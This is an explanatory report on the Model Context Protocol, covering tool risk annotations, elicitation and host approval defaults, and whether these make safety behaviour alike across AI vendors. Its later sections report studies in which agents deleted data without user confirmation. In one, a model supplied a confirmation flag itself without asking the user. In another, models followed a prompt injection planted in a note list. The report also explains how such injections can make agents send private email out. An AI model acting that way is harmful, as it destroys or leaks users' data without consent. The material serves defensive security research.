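# Do Shared Agent Interfaces Make Safety Behavior More Alike Across AI Vendors?

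## What do AI agents from different vendors share, and what does each vendor still decide?

An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools to read files, query databases, send messages or edit code. The model usually comes from a vendor such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, while the tools come from many other companies and from volunteers. For a long time, developers wrote a separate connector for each pair of agent and tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol that replaces those connectors with a common format. Someone who runs a document store can write one program for it, and agents from rival vendors can all call that program in the same way.

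Each vendor also takes its own safety precautions, training its models to refuse certain requests and building applications that pause before a risky step. These precautions may be growing more alike now that the agents act through one interface. A precaution that worked with a vendor's own tools may also leave a gap when the tools come from somebody else. Both possibilities depend on how much of an agent's behavior the protocol determines.

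### How rivals came to share a protocol

Anthropic released the protocol as open source on November 25, 2024 (*Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, 2024). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced support on March 26, 2025, which SiliconANGLE found notable because Anthropic was OpenAI's best-funded startup rival (*OpenAI adds support for Anthropic’s MCP LLM connectivity protocol*, 2025). In April, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, promised that the Gemini models would support MCP, in a post reproduced in Neowin's *Google announces support for Anthropic's MCP standard for Gemini models and SDK*. By December 2025, Microsoft Copilot and the code editors Cursor and Visual Studio Code had also adopted MCP, and the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) counted more than 10,000 published servers, the programs that offer tools over MCP. That month, Bachman and Berenberg (2025) announced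 support for Google's own services in *Announcing Model Context Protocol (MCP) support for Google services*.

In December 2025, Anthropic donated the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund under the Linux Foundation that it had co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block (Anthropic, *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*). Under the arrangement described at the time, the fund's board handles money, membership and the approval of new projects, while the protocol's maintainers keep control of its technical direction (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Those maintainers work for competing companies. Nick Cooper of OpenAI is one of the core maintainers, and the project added Clare Liguori of Amazon Web Services in April 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Rival vendors therefore have a body in which they could agree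 on common safety rules, if they chose to.

### One request, from the user to the server and back

Suppose a user types "delete the old draft" into an assistant that has access to a document store. The application the user is typing into is the host, which runs the model and forwards its tool calls. Visual Studio Code is the example host in the introductory documentation of the Model Context Protocol. The document store has a server, which may run on the user's machine or across the internet and is often written by someone other than the model's vendor. For each server, the host contains a small connector that the specification calls a "client". Because clients are part of the host, the rules for clients are in practice rules for whoever builds the host.

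The host first sends the server a `tools/list` message, and the server returns a list of its tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* specifies that each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for the inputs. An entry may also have annotations, which are labels that mark a tool as, for example, read-only or destructive. In this case, the list might include one tool for searching documents and another for deleting them. The host then gives the model the list and the user's sentence.

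The model then chooses which tools to call, probably the search tool to find out which draft the user means and then the deletion tool. Its output only names a tool and supplies the arguments. The host turns that output into a `tools/call` message and sends it to the server, which runs the deletion and returns either a result or an error. The host passes this back to the model, which tells the user that the draft is gone if the deletion succeeded.

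Something could have stopped the deletion at several points along this path. First, the model could have refused the user's request. Refusals come mostly from the vendor's training, and MCP has no message for them. When a model refuses, the host never sends `tools/call`, so the server cannot distinguish a refusal from a user changing their mind.

If the model chooses the deletion tool, the host can still block the call or ask the user to confirm it first. Many hosts have permission modes, which set which actions run immediately, which need confirmation, and which the host blocks. The same model with the same tool may therefore delete the draft without asking in one host and wait for the user's approval in another.

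The server can also reject malformed input, limit the rate of calls, or refuse deletions from accounts that lack permission. It can hide the tool altogether, because the list of tools it returns may depend on the credentials sent with the request. A careful developer might have the tool move documents to a trash folder, so that a mistaken deletion does little harm whatever the model and the host did beforehand.

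No single party has all the information about a tool call. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) keeps the full conversation in the host and gives each server only the information it needs. The document server receives an instruction to delete a document and the document's identifier. It cannot determine from these whether the user wanted the deletion or the agent was following a prompt injection, meaning instructions planted in content that an agent reads, which it may follow as if they came from its user. The model has the conversation and a description of the tool, but not the tool's code. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, points out that a model's safety filters cannot detect the downstream consequences of a tool call.

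Everything passes through the host, so the architecture makes it responsible for enforcing consent and security policy. The designers also wanted servers to be extremely easy to build, so they moved the complicated duties to the host. This puts much of the responsibility for safety in the component that each vendor builds for itself. In December 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation published a write-up of Pavan Madduri's ten test cases with goose, an open-source host from Block. It draws the same boundaries between model decisions, host permissions and server responses.

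### What the specification requires and what it recommends

The overview of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification adopts a convention from Internet standards that gives a few words fixed meanings only when they appear in capitals. MUST marks an absolute requirement, so an implementation that breaks it does not conform to the standard. SHOULD marks a strong recommendation, which a developer may depart from for a good reason after weighing the consequences.

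The tools page of the Model Context Protocol says there SHOULD always be "a human in the loop with the ability to ..." which is a recommendation rather than a requirement. It also recommends that applications show which tools the model can reach and present confirmation prompts. However, the page states that "the protocol itself does not mandate any specific user interaction model." A pop-up for each call would satisfy the recommendation, and arguably so would a stop button beside a running list of actions, but the two give a user very different chances of stopping an unwanted action in time. The large update of July 2026 kept the wording of the previous revision.

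The specification's overview has stricter wording, "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but the lowercase "must" is not binding under the specification's own convention. According to the overview, MCP also "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". This is as much a fact about protocols in general as a choice by the maintainers. A server receives the same `tools/call` message whether or not a person approved it. A host that runs every call without asking goes against the recommendation but can still work with every existing server.

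### Questions that come from the server

A server's author who does not want to rely on the host's confirmation can instead use elicitation, the MCP feature by which a server asks the user a question through the host. When the document server in the example receives the call to delete the draft, it holds off and returns an interim result of the type `input_required`, with a message for the user and a short form, perhaps a single yes-or-no field. The host displays the form, collects the answer and sends the original call again with the answer attached. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) lists three possible answers: accept, decline, and cancel, which means the user closed the question without choosing. For passwords and payment details, the server has to use a different mode, which sends the user to a web page so that the secret never passes through the host.

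The specification does bind hosts on elicitation. A host that supports it MUST make clear which server is requesting information and MUST offer clear ways to decline and to cancel. In the June 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025), these requirements were only recommendations, marked SHOULD. The maintainers can therefore turn a recommendation about the user's screen into a requirement, which makes it more significant that they have not done so for the confirmation of ordinary tool calls.

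Elicitation has limits as a safeguard. Hosts do not have to support it, and a server must not send a kind of question that the host has not declared it can handle. The document server's developer therefore has to decide in advance whether, on a host without the feature, the server goes ahead with deleting the draft (fail-open) or refuses (fail-closed). The protocol permits either. The reply to a question contains the chosen action and any form data but no proof that a person gave it, so the server has to rely on the host. The host's confirmation is also independent of the server's question, so one request to delete a draft can produce two questions in one application and none in another.

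Some service providers still want the feature. Supabase, a database company, plans to use it to confirm the cost of a new project before creating it, and to ask for confirmation before running a query that would delete data. Inian Parameshwaran, the company's head of product, said in the Model Context Protocol's release announcement (2026) that earlier versions of the protocol made this hard because Supabase's server doesn't store session data between requests.

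The July 2026 revision removed that obstacle by making MCP stateless. Each request now carries its own protocol version and a list of what the host supports, so any copy of a server can answer it. Instead of both sides holding a connection open, a server returns an interim result and waits for a second call. The revision also tightened the authorization rules and set up a formal system of optional extensions. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists several features for retirement after at least twelve months, including "roots", through which the host tells a server which folders to work in. The suggested replacements are tool inputs and each server's own configuration. A user who wants to keep an agent out of certain folders will then have one fewer shared signal and depend more on how each server's author handles folder limits.

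Vendors share several interfaces besides MCP. Agent2Agent, which Google announced in April 2025 and later gave to the Linux Foundation, lets agents from different vendors find one another and exchange messages about a task. The Agent Client Protocol connects coding agents to editors, and its project has proposed adding an elicitation feature that follows MCP's. AGENTS.md, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is a convention for a text file that gives coding agents project-specific guidance. The Agentic AI Foundation counted more than 60,000 projects and agent frameworks that had adopted it by that December. Many vendors also accept requests in a common model API format, often OpenAI's, so a developer can swap one company's model for another's with little new code.

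### The same labels or the same behavior

Vendors can be "more alike" in their labels or in their behavior. They share labels when their products use the same names and fields, such as the same `tools/call` message, the same values for accept and decline, and the same mark on a destructive tool (one whose effects are hard to undo). They share behavior when the same request, in the same circumstances, has the same outcome. Common labels make common behavior easier to build but don't guarantee it.

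Developers can send tool calls in the same way and still differ on whether to ask the user first. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 host applications with public code on GitHub. Of these, 81.1% used one of the official software kits to communicate with servers, but only 37.2% had an approval step that blocks a tool call until the user answers. The sample excludes closed products such as the ChatGPT desktop app, so these figures don't establish what the largest vendors do.

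Shared labels are the easier of the two to establish. A researcher can count how many servers fill in a given field and how many hosts act on it, and check whether vendors drop their private equivalents as those counts rise.

Two tests of behavior measure different things. One checks whether the spread between vendors is narrower after they adopted MCP than before. Suppose five vendors' agents each receive the request to delete a draft 100 times. If the most cautious agent once asked for confirmation in 90 runs and the least cautious in 20, and the figures are now 70 and 55, the vendors have converged. This would not prove that MCP was the cause, since vendors also copy one another's products and answer to the same customers and regulators. Comparing these results with precautions that MCP does not affect would help, because a general drift toward similar products should appear there too.

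The other test holds the tools fixed and compares vendors at a single moment. A small difference would show that vendors behave alike now, but they may have done so before the protocol existed. A large difference would be more informative because it would show that a common interface is not enough to produce common behavior. The result also depends on what else the researcher holds fixed. If every model runs in the same host, they all get that host's confirmation prompts, so the test shows only differences between models. If each model runs in its own vendor's application, the test is closer to what users experience, but if a file is deleted without confirmation, the cause could be either the model or a host setting.

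## Has the shared protocol given vendors a common way to label risky tools?

Since its March 2025 revision, MCP has let servers attach four yes-or-no labels, whose names all end in "Hint", to each tool in the list they return. A host can read these labels before it runs anything. In principle, the labels on one company's deletion tool could therefore trigger the same safeguards in every vendor's application.

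### The four hints, applied to three tools

Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for one of the official software development kits, gives each hint a definition and a default. `readOnlyHint` is true if the tool changes nothing. `destructiveHint` is true if the tool can make destructive changes, and false if it only adds things. `idempotentHint` is true if repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect. `openWorldHint` is true if the tool deals with an open-ended set of outside entities, as a web search does, and false if the set is closed, as with a memory store. The destructive and idempotent hints matter mainly for tools that change something, so a host can disregard them on a read-only tool.

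When a server leaves out a hint, the default is the riskier value. An unlabeled tool therefore counts as one that changes things, may destroy them, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. The table shows these defaults and one reasonable way to label three common tools.

| Hint | Default | Search email | Send email | Delete file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | false | true | false | false |
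| `destructiveHint` | true | not relevant | false | true |
| `idempotentHint` | false | not relevant | false | true |
| `openWorldHint` | true | true | true | false |

The file deletion tool is the easiest to label. The documentation for Nuxt, a web framework, gives the same four values to a tool that deletes a user account, and explains that deleting the same user twice has no additional effect. Setting `openWorldHint` to false assumes that the files are in a closed store, such as the user's own disk.

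Two careful developers can disagree about whether to mark the same tool as open-world. An email search tool changes nothing, but it should arguably be marked open-world because the messages it returns may come from anyone. A developer could also argue that a mailbox is a closed store. Hungerford, Morrow and Chang (2026) call the open-world hint the one most sensitive to deployment context in *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a post on the Model Context Protocol blog, because "external" might mean outside the machine or outside the company's network.

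The tool for sending email exposes a gap in the definitions. A sent message adds something and deletes nothing, so the correct value of `destructiveHint` is false. But the sender can't reliably recall the message, so the tool is destructive in the broader sense that its effects are hard to undo. If the server's author had omitted the hint, it would have defaulted to true. A host that asks for confirmation only when `destructiveHint` is true would therefore ask before sending email with the unlabeled tool, but not with the correctly labeled one. The host can avoid this by also checking `openWorldHint`, but the specification includes no instruction to do so.

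The labels are meant for the host, not the model. *Annotations*, an early piece of official documentation, described them as metadata that improves the user's experience "without affecting model context". When a model identifies a tool as dangerous, it usually does so from the tool's name and description.

### What is a label worth if the server may lie?

Developers considered simpler designs before the four hints were added. In February 2025, bilby91 (2025) first thought of a flag that would ask for confirmation directly, then suggested a single flag for operations that need heightened security, in *Add sensitive flag for the Tool*. The four hints describe what a tool does, and the host decides how to respond.

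During the review of the hints, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". The information would be valuable if a host could trust it, but a server can declare a tool read-only even if it deletes the user's files. Basil Hosmer, another participant, argued that hosts should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even `title`, which only supplies a display name.

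Hungerford and colleagues describe the outcome as a compromise. The maintainers called every annotation a hint, told hosts to distrust hints by default, and left each host to decide how much weight to give them. The tools page of the Model Context Protocol requires hosts to consider annotations untrusted unless they come from trusted servers.

A false label does the most harm when it makes a tool look safer than it is. A host that relies on a false `readOnlyHint` may skip a confirmation that would have saved the user's files, whereas a false warning leads only to one unnecessary question. Warnings from an unknown server add almost no information, because the defaults already set all four labels to their riskiest values. A host that follows both the defaults and the rule on distrust will treat every tool from an untrusted server as risky, whatever its labels, so the labels can change what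 happens only after the host has decided to trust the server.

The specification gives no test for deciding which servers to trust. According to Hungerford and colleagues, most hosts treat every installed server as trusted. Another host could trust only servers that a company runs itself, and both could claim to follow the rule. Yet given the same `readOnlyHint`, one would run the tool at once and the other would ask the user first. An outside observer would also struggle to detect a violation, because the rule governs whether a host trusts a label, which no MCP message records.

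Even an accurate label only describes what a tool does. If a company needs a guarantee that a tool cannot send data out, Hungerford and colleagues recommend network controls or a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach. They would use the labels as one of several inputs to a policy, such as a rule that no destructive tool runs without approval.

### Risks that arise from combinations of tools

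An agent that can both search and send email can leak private messages. A stranger's email may contain a prompt injection that tells the agent to send those messages to an address the stranger chooses. An agent with only the search tool could read the injection but would have no tool for passing on what it reads, and an agent with only the send tool could contact outsiders but couldn't read the mailbox.

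Simon Willison, a software developer and writer, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Hungerford and colleagues cite a demonstration in which researchers combined a calendar server with a tool for running code on the user's machine. Such combinations predate MCP, and an agent that can run any command is exposed whether the tool came through the protocol or was part of the host. MCP makes them easier to assemble, because users routinely connect servers from several developers in one session. None of those developers knows which other tools the user has connected, so none can write a label that describes the combined risk.

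A host sees the whole list of tools, but the four hints give it too little information. No hint marks private data. `openWorldHint` has the same value for a web search, which brings in untrusted text, and an email tool, which can send private text out. `readOnlyHint` could mislead the host, because searching a mailbox is read-only and so seems safe to approve automatically, yet it supplies both private data and untrusted content.

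Combinations of tool calls can also do harm without an attacker. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent with 1,500 euros to spend on a trip. To save time, it books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel in parallel. Both calls succeed, but together they exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel but cannot get a refund for the flight. Correct labels on both tools would not have prevented this, because the hints have no field for whether a server can cancel an action, hold it provisionally or quote a price first.

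One remedy would be for the host to treat a session as tainted once the agent has read untrusted content, and from then on require approval for any tool that can send data out. Because the host enforces this rule, it doesn't depend on the model recognizing an injection. The host would need labels showing whether each tool can read private data, read untrusted content or send data out.

### How many tools carry the labels?

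Trofimov and Novikov took a snapshot of the official MCP registry, a public directory of servers, on July 27, 2026. They asked all 9,234 servers with a remote address for their tool lists, without calling any tool. At least one tool was listed by 4,838 servers, for a total of 98,291 tools. Of these tools, 74.0% carry at least one hint and 61.7% carry all four, so by this measure the labels look well established.

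Much of this comes from a single publisher, which contributed 44,227 of the tools (45.0%) and filled in all four hints for every one. Among the remaining tools, 52.8% carry at least one hint and 30.3% carry all four. The most common combination in the full data (read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world) covers 39.9% of all tools but only 7.3% of those from other publishers, where the most common choice is no annotation, at 47.2%. These lower figures are a better guide to what server authors generally do, because the higher ones largely reflect one organization's template.

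`destructiveHint`, the hint that matters most for a confirmation, is rarer still where it applies. It is present on 65.8% of all tools, but most of those are read-only, so it has no meaning for them. Only 12.9% of tools have a value that applies, and only 3.1% declare that they can do something destructive. Unlike the other figures, these barely change when the large publisher is excluded. The low share does not establish that destructive tools are rare. Some developers may have left the hint out, and others may have marked a tool for sending messages as non-destructive, as the definition allows. The survey recorded what servers declare, so it cannot distinguish these cases from harmless tools.

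*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) examined servers that users install on their own machines. Afsar drew 400 at random from 7,258 active servers in npm, a public library of JavaScript packages, and tried to start each one once, without repairing it or supplying passwords. The 195 that started offered 2,766 tools, 58.8% of which had no annotations. Of the 194 servers with at least one tool, 72 had annotations on every tool and 122 had none.

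That all-or-none pattern suggests that developers make one decision about labeling for a whole project instead of weighing each tool separately. The pattern may not be universal, because an earlier run of Afsar's study found four servers that had labeled only some of their tools. Developers who add labels usually vary the values between tools. Trofimov and Novikov found that among servers with several tools and at least one hint, 76.7% use more than one combination of values. The distinctions are still coarse, because a typical server gives about four-fifths of its tools the same combination.

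In one survey 74.0% of tools carry a label, and in the other only 41.2% do. The large publisher accounts for most of the difference, and removing it narrows the gap from about 33 percentage points to under 12. The rest may come from the kinds of server each survey covered. The larger survey left out servers that run only on a user's machine, because querying them would have meant running unknown code, while Afsar looked only at that kind. Companies that host a service online may also label tools more carefully than volunteers who publish a package, though neither survey tests this.

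Chance could also explain much of the remainder. One server in Afsar's sample offered 300 tools, more than a tenth of the total. Because a server's tools are either all labeled or all unlabeled, that one server could move the labeled share of tools by almost 11 points. Counting servers instead of tools, the labeled share is 37%. Neither survey weights tools by use, so a deletion tool with millions of calls counts the same as one nobody has ever run.

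Popularity alone evidently doesn't guarantee that a server labels its tools. Afsar ran the same test on a hand-picked group of reference and community servers and found 41.5% of tools unlabeled, compared with 58.8% in the random draw. But *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,856 tools from 100 servers ranked by their popularity on GitHub, and only 325 (17.5%) had annotations. The paper's vulnerability records run to February 2026, so its sample is probably older than the other two, and labeling may have spread since.

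The project was slow to add the hints to its own examples. "Everything" is an official server that demonstrates MCP's features, and until May 2026 only one of its 18 tools had the hints. Hungerford (posting as olaservo, 2026) proposed labels for all 18 that January in *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message*. The project merged the change almost fourteen months after the hints entered the specification.

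### Proposals for richer labels

By March 2026, contributors had filed five proposals for new annotations or closely related features. Three would each add a single hint, for unsafe output, secrets or trust. Such hints are hard to rely on, partly because a server that falsely labels a tool as read-only would presumably also set `trustedHint` to true.

GitHub and OpenAI wrote SEP-1913, a broader draft on trust and sensitivity, after running into the gaps while operating MCP in their own products. It mainly adds labels for the results of a call, as well as for the tool. Sam Morrow of GitHub summarized the draft in November 2025 in the discussion of *SEP-1862* (2025), a related proposal for checks before a call. The new fields would mark a result as sensitive, private, drawn from the open world or showing signs of malicious activity, and would record where it came from. The draft allows a separate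 label for each item in a result, because one search can return both a newsletter and a bank statement.

The labels would then follow the data. After the mailbox search returns the bank statement, the host would carry the "sensitive" mark through the rest of the session and attach it to later requests. When the model tries to send an email, the host could detect from the mark that private data is involved and ask the user, even if the email tool's own labels had not changed. This addresses the problem of combinations much more directly than a fixed label on each tool. However, the search server must still identify the bank statement as sensitive, and a host that dropped the mark would lose the protection even if other vendors' hosts preserved it.

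*SEP-1862* addresses another weakness of fixed labels. One tool may read or delete depending on its arguments, so a fixed label has to cover the worst thing the tool might do. A check just before execution could instead give the host a label for the particular call.

More labels would not necessarily produce safer behavior. Jonathan Hefner, an MCP maintainer, commented on an early draft of another proposal that it was unclear "how a client would behave differently" on seeing its annotations. Hungerford and colleagues turned this into a test, under which an annotation probably doesn't belong in the protocol if it changes nothing the host does. They would also exclude labels that are useful only if true, since those need enforcement elsewhere. A company can already try out private labels in a general-purpose field called `_meta`, but other vendors' hosts will not understand them. If each vendor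 relied on that field, they would end up with separate sets of labels.

Developers also disagree about how many annotations they want. According to Hungerford and colleagues, developers of autonomous agents tend to see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes, while large organizations want more annotations than now exist. A new annotation that a large organization considers essential may make no difference in the autonomous agents' behavior.

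### The interest group and the release schedule

The Tool Annotations Interest Group exists to consider these proposals together. When it was forming in March 2026, the announced participants included Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare and Anthropic, companies that build both hosts and servers. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated April 20, 2026, lists a narrower group of eight people, with Morrow and OpenAI's Robert Reichel as facilitators. Five work for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, and the others come from OpenAI, Cloudflare and the retailer Nordstrom. Anthropic, Amazon and Google have no one on the list.

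Rival vendors are working together on common labels, though fewer vendors are involved than the announcement suggested. The group's charter limits it to recommendations, and any change to the specification has to go through the project's proposal process. The group left basic questions open, including whether tool results should carry labels at all and whether a few well-defined hints are better than a large vocabulary.

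The group's trial repository, Model Context Protocol's *experimental-ext-tool-annotations* (2026), dates from March 17, 2026, and was still very small that June. Kapil Sharma (kapil8811), a member from Microsoft, offered it a working version of SEP-1913 in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*. It includes a mock clinic server with eight labeled tools and a demonstration in which the labels prevent a data leak between several agents. The contribution was still awaiting acceptance when the discussion was copied, so it is evidence that developers can build the scheme, but not that vendors have adopted it.

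None of the proposals has been added to the standard. The Model Context Protocol's changelog for the July 2026 revision does not mention tool annotations, and its index of accepted and final proposals, which has entries as late as October 2026, includes none of the drafts. The shared vocabulary still consists of only the four hints from March 2025.

New risk labels are also not among the maintainers' current priorities. The Model Context Protocol's roadmap, updated on November 16, 2026, lists five areas, including messaging between hosts and servers during long-running tasks, agent identity and the format of tool results. Its item on "primitive annotations" concerns labels for the intended audience and priority of a piece of content, not risk. Most developers have not adopted those labels, and the maintainers are considering whether to retire them, which suggests that a new optional label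 may not spread by itself.

Under the roadmap, the older draft proposals remain valid, but each needs a sponsor, either a working group or the core maintainers, before its next formal review. The Tool Annotations Interest Group cannot sponsor a draft itself, so it would have to persuade one of them. The next release is due on March 30, 2027, and Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) requires every proposal in that release to be final by mid-January. A draft that misses the deadline can enter the release planned for September 2027 at the earliest. Richer labels are therefore unlikely to appear in the March release.

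Vendors share a vocabulary for the effects of a single tool, but not for private data or the risks of combining tools, and server authors use the existing labels unevenly. With the large publisher excluded, Trofimov and Novikov's survey contains about fifteen tools with no annotations for every tool labeled destructive. A host that applied the defaults strictly would treat all of those unlabeled tools as potentially destructive, including many that only look something up. Some vendors' tool directories now require labels, which may improve coverage. For now, each vendor has to choose between interrupting users often and relaxing the defaults, and Hungerford and colleagues report that hosts already differ in how strictly they apply them.

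## Does the same risky tool call lead to the same confirmation in every application?

The protocol requires neither the host nor the server to ask for confirmation, so a destructive tool call may run without anyone being asked. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) read the source code of servers and hosts and combined the results to estimate how often this would happen.

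They count a tool as destructive if a call to it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. This is broader than the official definition of `destructiveHint`, which doesn't cover sending an email.

### What servers do before a destructive call

Yao and colleagues sort destructive tools into five tiers by the strongest confirmation the server applies under its default settings.

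| Tier | What the server does before the tool runs | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing, and the tool has no destructive label | 70% |
| T1 | Nothing, but the tool has a destructive label | 20% |
| T2 | Requires a confirmation value that the model can supply itself | 8.9% |
| T3 | Asks the user if the host can relay the question, and otherwise goes ahead (fail-open) | 0.2% |
| T4 | Refuses unless a person has answered (fail-closed) | 0.5% |

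T0 and T1 together make up the estimated 90% of destructive tools with no server-side confirmation (95% interval 82 to 95). T2 is less safe than it looks because a typical T2 tool rejects the first call with a message telling the model, not the user, to set `confirm=true`. In tests with one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash set this value on its first call in 135 of 160 runs, before the server had requested it and without consulting the user.

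The sample comes from the official MCP registry, which listed 29,242 GitHub repositories. Yao and colleagues kept the 17,554 that were public, not archived, not copies of other projects, and written in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript. From these, they took the 200 with the most stars and another 800 at random. A rule-based program found 16,711 tools in the sampled repositories and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive, based on their names, labels, descriptions and confirmation code. The researchers set aside 100 tools they had used to develop the program, then drew 366 of the flagged tools, spread across the tiers. Two language models from different vendors coded each tool separately, and a third settled disagreements. The models classified 269 of the tools as destructive.

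The researchers then weighted each coded tool to represent the uncoded tools as well. For example, the program had provisionally placed 356 tools from the 200 most-starred repositories in T0, and the researchers coded 51 of them, so each counts as about seven tools. In the random sample of 800 repositories, they coded 71 of 404 such tools, so each counts as 5.7 tools within the sample. The 800 repositories represent 17,354, so this figure is multiplied by 21.7, which gives a weight of about 123.

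The flagging program caught only 54 of the 319 destructive tools that Yao and colleagues found when they listed every tool in 40 of the repositories. Every destructive tool it missed belonged to T0, T1 or T2. The shares in the table are corrected for these misses, which would otherwise make servers appear more careful than they are.

The 90% figure is fairly stable, staying between 87% and 91% when any one repository that contained missed tools is left out. The split between T0 and T1 is much less certain, with an interval of 43% to 88% for T0 alone. Two people checked 60 of the coded tools and agreed with the models' tier for 58. In every disagreement over whether a tool was destructive, the models had labeled it destructive and the people had not, as with renaming a project.

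Few servers use elicitation; only 36 of the 1,000 repositories mention it. In 19 of those, 168 tools ask the user by default before taking a destructive action. If the host cannot relay the question, 38 of these tools refuse to act, 30 go ahead, and 100 fall back on a value that the model can set. For more than three-quarters of these tools, the safeguard therefore depends on the user's host.

### What hosts do by default

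Yao and colleagues also chose 41 popular open-source hosts. Twenty-five are applications, such as coding agents and chat programs, and 16 are software development kits (SDKs), which developers use to build their own agents. An AI coding agent traced what each host does with an ordinary MCP tool call in a fresh installation. A second agent, from a different vendor, independently traced 20 of the hosts, and its findings matched the first agent's for all 20.

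Thirty-two of the 41 hosts have no approval step by default: all 16 SDKs and 16 of the 25 applications, including Cline, Goose, LibreChat and Open WebUI. Seven applications prompt before ordinary calls: VS Code, Gemini CLI, Zed, Crush, Continue, Jan and Kimi Code CLI. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the terminal, uses the tool's annotations to decide whether to prompt. Qwen Code, which began as a copy of Gemini CLI, has replaced that program's prompt with a language model that classifies each call.

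A few of the 32 applications have narrower checks that an ordinary deletion would not trigger. For instance, LobeHub asks the user to confirm blacklisted shell commands and paths to files that hold credentials, but not calls to a deletion tool on a server the user has added.

The vendor is a poor predictor of whether a risky tool call triggers a confirmation prompt. Google's Gemini CLI prompts before every call, while its Agent Development Kit has no approval step unless a developer adds one. Microsoft's VS Code prompts, but its Semantic Kernel, AutoGen and Agent Framework do not. OpenAI's Codex CLI prompts, but its Agents SDK does not. Differences within a single company are as large as any between companies, which suggests that vendors do not each follow one safety policy. The SDKs have a reason to leave approval off, since a developer may be building something with no user present. Twelve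 of the 16 SDKs offer either an approval option or a general hook where a developer can add one.

### One database server in four hosts

Yao and colleagues describe a database server in the official registry with a tool that deletes an entire database. The tool prompts the user to confirm through elicitation, but proceeds without confirmation if the host does not support elicitation. The table applies their findings about four hosts to this tool and to a hypothetical version that cancels the deletion in that case.

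| Host | Host prompts | Host relays the server's question | Actual tool (fail-open) | Imaginary tool (fail-closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VS Code | Yes | Yes | User answers twice | User answers twice |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | No | User answers once | User approves, then the server refuses |
| Goose | No | Yes | User answers once | User answers once |
| Cline | No | No | Database dropped without a question | Server refuses |

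The model could send the same `tools/call` message in all four cases. A developer who tests the server in Goose will see the question appear and has no reason to suspect that it never appears in Cline. The fail-closed version protects the Cline user but makes the tool useless in both Cline and Gemini CLI, even though the Gemini CLI user has just said yes.

Server developers and host vendors have each given reasons for leaving confirmation to the other. A server for QGIS, a mapping program, skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". A server for Kubernetes, a system that manages clusters of computers, also proceeds by default when it cannot ask the user through elicitation. On the host side, OpenAI's *Define tools* warns server developers that annotations do not replace server-side confirmation for consequential actions. Both positions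 are reasonable, since the specification recommends that hosts keep a person in the loop, and a server's developers know best which of its actions are consequential. But when a server that relies on the host for confirmation is used with a host that relies on the server, a destructive call such as deleting a database runs without any confirmation.

### How many combinations run without approval?

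Yao and colleagues paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each of the 25 applications and determined whether the default settings enforce human approval. Sixteen of the applications (64.0%) have no approval step, but the server can still intervene. Servers request approval through elicitation in 2.0% of all pairs and through a separate channel, such as an approval web page, in 0.9%, and they refuse the call in 0.4%. This leaves 60.7% of pairs in which the destructive tool runs unapproved.

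When the host does not request confirmation, the server compensates in only about one pair in twenty. In nearly all other cases, the host's default determines whether a confirmation appears.

The unapproved share across all 41 hosts is 74.9%, or 77.3% after correcting for destructive tools that the flagging program missed. The figure for applications alone is more informative because the full set includes SDKs. People don't type requests into SDKs, and developers may add approval steps to the applications they build with them.

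The host matters so much that the result depends on which hosts are included. When Yao and colleagues added seven closed-source applications (Claude Code, Claude Desktop, Cursor, Junie, Kiro, LM Studio and Devin Desktop) to the original 25, the share of unapproved pairs fell from 60.7% to 47.5%. The original share is equivalent to about 15 applications with every pair unapproved, and 15 out of 32 is already close to 47.5%, so the seven added applications contributed almost no unapproved pairs. For these seven, the researchers had to rely on the vendors' published documentation rather than on code.

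Both percentages count each pair once, however many people use that tool in that host, so they don't measure the share of destructive calls that go unapproved in daily use. That share could be far below 47.5% if most people work in a few applications that prompt, and some operators lower it further by turning on approvals that are off by default. But users can choose "always allow" after the first few prompts, which could push it higher. The net effect of these choices can't be determined from source code alone.

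### What happened when the software ran

To check their reading of the code, Yao and colleagues connected seven hosts to a harmless test server that keeps a list of notes in memory, and asked each host to delete the note titled "old draft". When the deletion tool had only a destructive label, the coding agent opencode and four SDKs deleted the note without prompting the user. Crush and Codex CLI each showed an approval dialog, and cancelling it stopped the call. When Codex CLI ran with no user present, it rejected the call because nobody could approve it. The results matched the source code with one exception: the released version of opencode lacked the elicitation support found in its repository.

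They then ran five low-cost models through the four SDKs, with a prompt injection in the list of notes telling the model to delete a second note. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never attempted the deletion. The other four models deleted the second note in 479 of 960 runs, with between 105 and 126 deletions in 240 runs for each SDK. This narrow range is what one would expect, since none of the four hosts has an approval step.

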